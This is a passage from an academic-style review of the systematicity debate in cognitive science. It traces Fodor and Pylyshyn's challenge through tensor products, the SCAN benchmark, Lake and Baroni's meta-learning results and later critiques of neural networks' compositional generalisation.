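4. The design of a network therefore leaves it a mystery why no one has only one of the two thoughts.

One could decide to build only networks that have both nodes or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates the pattern without explaining why nature produces only minds of that sort. If the explanation is that the network implements a symbolic system, they regard the symbolic system as the theory of the mind and the network as its hardware. *Systematicity redux* argues that a network theory therefore either fails to explain systematicity or is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

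Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a symbolic system could also be unsystematic, for example if it had a rule that allowed a particular name only at the start of a sentence. But someone would have to add that restriction, so they describe symbolic systems as systematic "by default". On this reading, the argument is about which theory needs fewer special assumptions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately avoided relying on people's ability to understand sentences of any length, because some defenders of networks denied that people have this ability. They also would not find it surprising, or very interesting, if a mind could draw a short inference but not a longer one of the same logical type. A network whose count drifts on long strings is therefore a weak example of the gaps they had in mind. The LSTMs described earlier that were trained mostly on long strings are a better example, because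 they handled many long strings of a^n b^n c^n but made errors on some short ones.

### Three responses from the 1980s and 1990s

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assume networks have no structured representations. Paul Smolensky had proposed the tensor product, one of the best-known ways to give networks such representations. It represents each word as one list of numbers and its role in the sentence as another, then multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second.

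Suppose "John" is (1, 0) and "the girl" is (0, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Each pairing of word and role gives a table of four numbers, and the network adds the tables together:

| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The left column of each table gives the lover. In the first sentence it is (1, 0), the code for John, and in the second it is (0, 1), the code for the girl. A network that codes sentences this way can represent both sentences because it uses the same codes for words and roles each time. The hand-built LSTM for nested brackets described earlier has a similar structure, with slots as the roles and brackets as the words that fill them.

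According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky agreed with his opponents that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically, while making networks systematic takes considerable ingenuity. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not actually present in the combined numbers, so they cannot guide later processing as the parts of a symbolic expression can. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that by then many other networks were said to meet the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they did.

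Robert Hadley made the question easier to test. In 1994 he proposed degrees of systematicity, based on how far a learner generalises beyond its training sentences:

- In weak systematicity, the learner handles new sentences, but every word in them has occurred in the same grammatical position in training.
- In quasi-systematicity, it also handles new sentences with embedded clauses, provided that each word has occurred in the same position in a simple sentence.
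- In strong systematicity, it handles words in positions where they never occurred in training, in both simple and embedded sentences.

Hadley thought that children reach the strong degree and that the networks of the time did not. The agreement tests with random words probably require only the weak degree, because most of the nouns will have appeared as subjects somewhere in 90 million words of training text.

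Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that networks trained by gradient descent do not extend rules outside their "training space", the range of features in their training examples. If he is right, they might not reach the strong degree. Suppose a network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, and all the training numbers are even, so the last input unit is always 0. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the weights from the last input unit never change, while the last output unit learns to stay at 0. Given 1111, the network will tend to answer 1110, although most people would assume that the last digit should be copied too.

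The conclusion that neural networks are not systematic depends on how the network codes its input. If a single unit held the whole number, a network that had learned to multiply by 1 would copy odd numbers as well as even ones. An LSTM counter has a similar advantage, because adding 1 is the same operation at 500 as at 5.

### New combinations and longer sequences

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested modern recurrent networks on these issues directly. Their data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the network has to produce two left turns, a jump and three steps. They tried 180 configurations of simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, with and without attention, and trained each five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration in each test:

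| Training commands | Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The first result is impressive. Even when Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM on only 4% of the commands, it got about 93% of the others right. But nearly all the parts of the test commands had appeared in training in other combinations.

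The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the contexts in which each action appeared during training. The networks were trained to produce a left turn in many contexts, because commands such as "walk left" also require one. They were trained to produce the jump action only in response to "jump" alone. This is much like the situation Marcus described, except that the unfamiliar part is how to use an output in other contexts.

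Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal states for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had evidently not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

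The network improved gradually as it saw more examples. With eight combined "jump" commands in the training data, it got 38.3% of the others right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Lake and Baroni expected a systematic learner to show an all-or-nothing pattern, because a person who grasps that "jump" is a verb like "run" needs no further examples.

The network also made systematic errors despite its high score on "turn left". In one typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It was right on "jump right and turn left twice" but wrong on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about this sort of gap. Length does not explain the error, because the failed command is the shorter of the two.

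Later studies qualified the result but did not reverse it. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested recurrent networks on combinations of familiar words withheld from training, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably better on this test, but according to Hupkes and colleagues, the study still concluded that they did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. It also describes earlier evidence as inconclusive, since Phillips found failures in 1998, for example, while Brakel and Frank found systematic behaviour in recurrent networks in 2009.

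### Can practice make a network systematic?

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) say that they have met the 1988 challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice at learning small artificial languages. In each training episode, the network reads 14 worked examples and a new query as one input and must answer the query. Each episode uses a new language, so the network cannot succeed by memorising word meanings. After training, its weights stay fixed, whereas in the meta-learning described earlier the network trains further on each new language.

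In one of these languages, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. A learner has to work out these rules from the examples and then combine them.

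Lake and Baroni's case is strongest where they compare the network with people rather than with an ideal. They gave the same task to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the queries right. The network got 82.4% right when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The best of ten trained networks got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

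The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one colour. Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training. As a result, the network predicted people's answers much better than a symbolic model that applies the correct rules with occasional random slips. This shows that perfect rule-following is a poor description of what people did in the experiment. It does not favour networks over symbolic models in general, because a symbolic model with the same human tendencies did equally well.

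A standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic parts made errors on 99.27% of commands in SCAN's "jump" test after ordinary training and on 0.22% after meta-learning. During meta-learning, the researchers swapped the meanings of words of the same type, which gave the network some information about which words are interchangeable. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the earlier failure did not come from a basic inability of neural networks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on a different task, in which a meta-trained network handled combinations of colours and animals that were not among its examples.

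Lake and Baroni report that their network got every command wrong in SCAN's test of longer sequences, which they regard as a test of productivity, largely separate from systematicity. They also say that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but does not by itself let a standard network handle episodes unlike those.

### Errors within the range of practice

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best of these networks on 100 random queries in the language Lake and Baroni had used with people. They varied which word stood for which colour or rule. The network was right on 51 queries whatever the words meant, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

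One query had the form "x surround y after z thrice". The network usually answered correctly when all three positions held the same colour word, but often failed when the first held a different one. Overall, it was right in 46% of cases. When yellow was the colour that the examples showed only by itself, it was right in 16% of cases, compared with 62% for green. If the network had learned a rule that applies to any colour, its accuracy should not depend on which colour was used.

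The training languages had rules that repeat an item two to eight times. When the examples demonstrated a rule that repeats an item once or nine times, the network could not learn it, or even copy the answers from the examples in its own input. This failure is consistent with Lake and Baroni's statement that their method does not extend outside the training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on rules that repeat an item fewer or more than four times, but not exactly four. It did not reliably learn rules that repeat an item four times, which is harder to explain in the same way because four is within that range.

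Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), who favour combining neural networks with symbolic methods, raised similar objections in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of the 200 languages in Lake and Baroni's validation set used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, with different words. The network's accuracy on its three worst languages was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the language with 41% accuracy, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

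Woydt and colleagues distinguish consistent errors from erratic ones. A learner that applies the wrong rule every time may still be able to follow rules. There is less reason to think this of a learner that answers similar queries inconsistently. They found both kinds of error.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, extended the tests to a meta-trained LSTM. On the standard test, the transformer got 95.2% right and the LSTM 87.8%. But as queries grew from two symbols to eight, the longest in training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%.

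Their most informative test used two rules, f, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and g, which keeps it. The examples showed both rules, alone and together, and left only one possible answer to each query. Willkomm and colleagues then gave the transformer queries with three operations in alternation:

| Query | Inner and outer parts, given separately | Whole query |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 98.8% | 0% |
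| g, f, g | 100% | 2.6% |

The transformer got every query right when all three operations were f, so the number of operations was not the problem. In most of the f, g, f queries, it answered as though the middle operation were also f. The LSTM got both parts right in only 7% and 17% of cases, so its failure on the whole queries is weak evidence about composition.

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply to Goodale and Mascarenhas, but Lake suggested to them that the order of the examples might explain the errors. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, accuracy on the "surround" query rose from 46% to 64%, so order explains only some of the errors.

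In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) defend neural networks more generally, arguing that standard training neither rewards them for handling new combinations nor gives them practice at it. They accept that meta-learning is still limited by how well networks generalise outside their training distribution. On their account, the transformer may have had too little practice with alternating operations, since about three-quarters of its training queries used at most one rule.

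Willkomm and colleagues anticipate that response. They say that more practice on a particular combination would make it familiar without enabling the network to work out the next unfamiliar one. They propose training on a wider range of languages to find out whether the failure disappears or only moves to more complex queries. That experiment would do much to settle the disagreement.

### What a failed test can mean

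A network may fail because its design cannot represent the rule. Showing this requires a proof, such as the one that state space models without negative multipliers cannot track parity at every length. Repeated training failures are not enough. On the "jump" test, meta-learning almost eliminated transformers' errors, which suggests that their design can represent the rule. Among recurrent networks, the model in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better on SCAN than earlier ones, but an improvement from changing the design does not prove that the ordinary design could not represent the rule.

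A network may fail these tests because training did not find the rule, even though the network's design allows it. A hand-built network that follows the rule exactly, such as the LSTM for a^n b^n, is good evidence that the design allows the rule. Differences between training runs are weaker evidence that training is at fault. *Jump to better conclusions* mentions a study by Liška and colleagues in which a small number of recurrent networks, identical except for their starting weights, learned to compose functions.

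An approximate solution may also be good enough for the training data. Comparing training losses can distinguish this from a poor search. If the exact solution has a lower loss than the trained network, training failed to find a better solution to its own objective. If the losses are equal, as they were for a^n b^n, the objective does not favour the exact solution. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for SCAN, but treating "jump" as a word unlike any other fits all the training commands, so the data alone do not rule it out.

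Finally, people may fail in the same way. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a deeply nested sentence may know the rule but run out of memory, and would do better with pencil and paper. A network's failures can be explained in the same way only if someone can identify what interferes and show that performance improves without it.

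Lake and Baroni ran a test of this kind in their first study. Their networks often ended long action sequences too soon, so the researchers forced them to continue to the correct length. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping hid some ability but did not account for the whole failure. The meta-trained networks of 2026 also tended to stop too soon, after eight symbols, but this cannot explain their errors on shorter answers.

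We lack human results for the hardest tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make the network's errors, but they did not test people. Willkomm and colleagues say that nobody knows how well people do on the alternating queries in their study. People got about a fifth of the original queries wrong, so we cannot assume they would do well on the alternating ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends less on which explanation is correct. They say that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity, and even one trained network with an arbitrary gap supports this claim. Such a network does not support the stronger claim that no neural network can be systematic, which they did not make.

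### What success would show

A network that passed every test described above could still have learned a large set of special cases, just as a list of four sentences is enough to cover a language that has only four. Willkomm and colleagues therefore rank the evidence. A high score on a standard benchmark is the weakest kind, and correct answers when researchers vary one feature at a time are stronger. The strongest evidence would come from recovering the rules from the network's internal computations and showing that they predict its answers. So far, they say, such analyses have explained only single tasks, such as the use of one rule.

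Even a complete analysis of one network would not answer the 1988 question of why all minds are systematic. Lake and Baroni's perfect score came from the best of ten runs, and an answer has to explain why people do not turn out like the networks from the other nine runs. The answer would have to show that a certain design, trained on a certain kind of experience, reliably produces systematic networks.

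Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) try to give a theory of this sort in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*. They study a chain of networks, each of which learns a language from the previous network's outputs. Each network stops training early, so whatever is hard to learn tends to disappear over the generations. In networks with a single layer of weights, the chain eventually loses the whole language. Deeper networks can keep its reusable parts, and networks become more systematic as the vocabulary grows.

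This result meets the demand for an explanation more directly than a test score can, because it follows from equations for how the networks learn. But the networks are linear and much simpler than an LSTM, so the result does not yet explain human language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that a network with reusable parts and general rules merely implements a symbolic system. If any successful network counts as an implementation, no network could refute them. The reply is stronger when the network's parts and operations match those of a symbolic theory exactly. If they match only approximately, as they might in a network that makes some of the same mistakes as people, the details of the network could explain things that the symbolic theory leaves out.

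### From small networks to large models

The networks in most of these studies are tiny by current standards. Results from an LSTM with a few hundred units, trained on 17,000 short commands, are weak evidence about a language model trained on trillions of words. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations, so a language model gets some of the practice that Lake and Baroni had to construct.

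Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large models may have a similar problem, hidden by the size of their training data. They did not test any large models, and the studies they cite concern earlier models. The 58% that Goodale and Mascarenhas quote for a language model on Lake and Baroni's task is GPT-4's score from 2023. Much more capable models have appeared since, so that score cannot show what language models are unable to do in 2026.

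Whether a model can work in steps also matters. The small meta-trained transformer had to give its answer directly, whereas a current language model can write down the result of each operation before starting the next. Since the small transformer got both parts of the alternating queries right when it received them separately, writing down intermediate results might be enough to solve the full queries. Woydt and colleagues argue that networks need to check and correct the rules they infer, and they describe the training of reasoning models as an important breakthrough in that direction.

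Conclusions about large models should be equally specific. Olmo-3-Hybrid scored at chance on swaps without special training, but that does not show that its design prevents it from doing the task, or that other large models fail at it.

Success by a large model would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn either. People wrote most of the text such models learn from, and a model could behave systematically because those people did. Its success would then not explain how people become systematic after hearing or reading only millions of words. In 2024, Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child gets.
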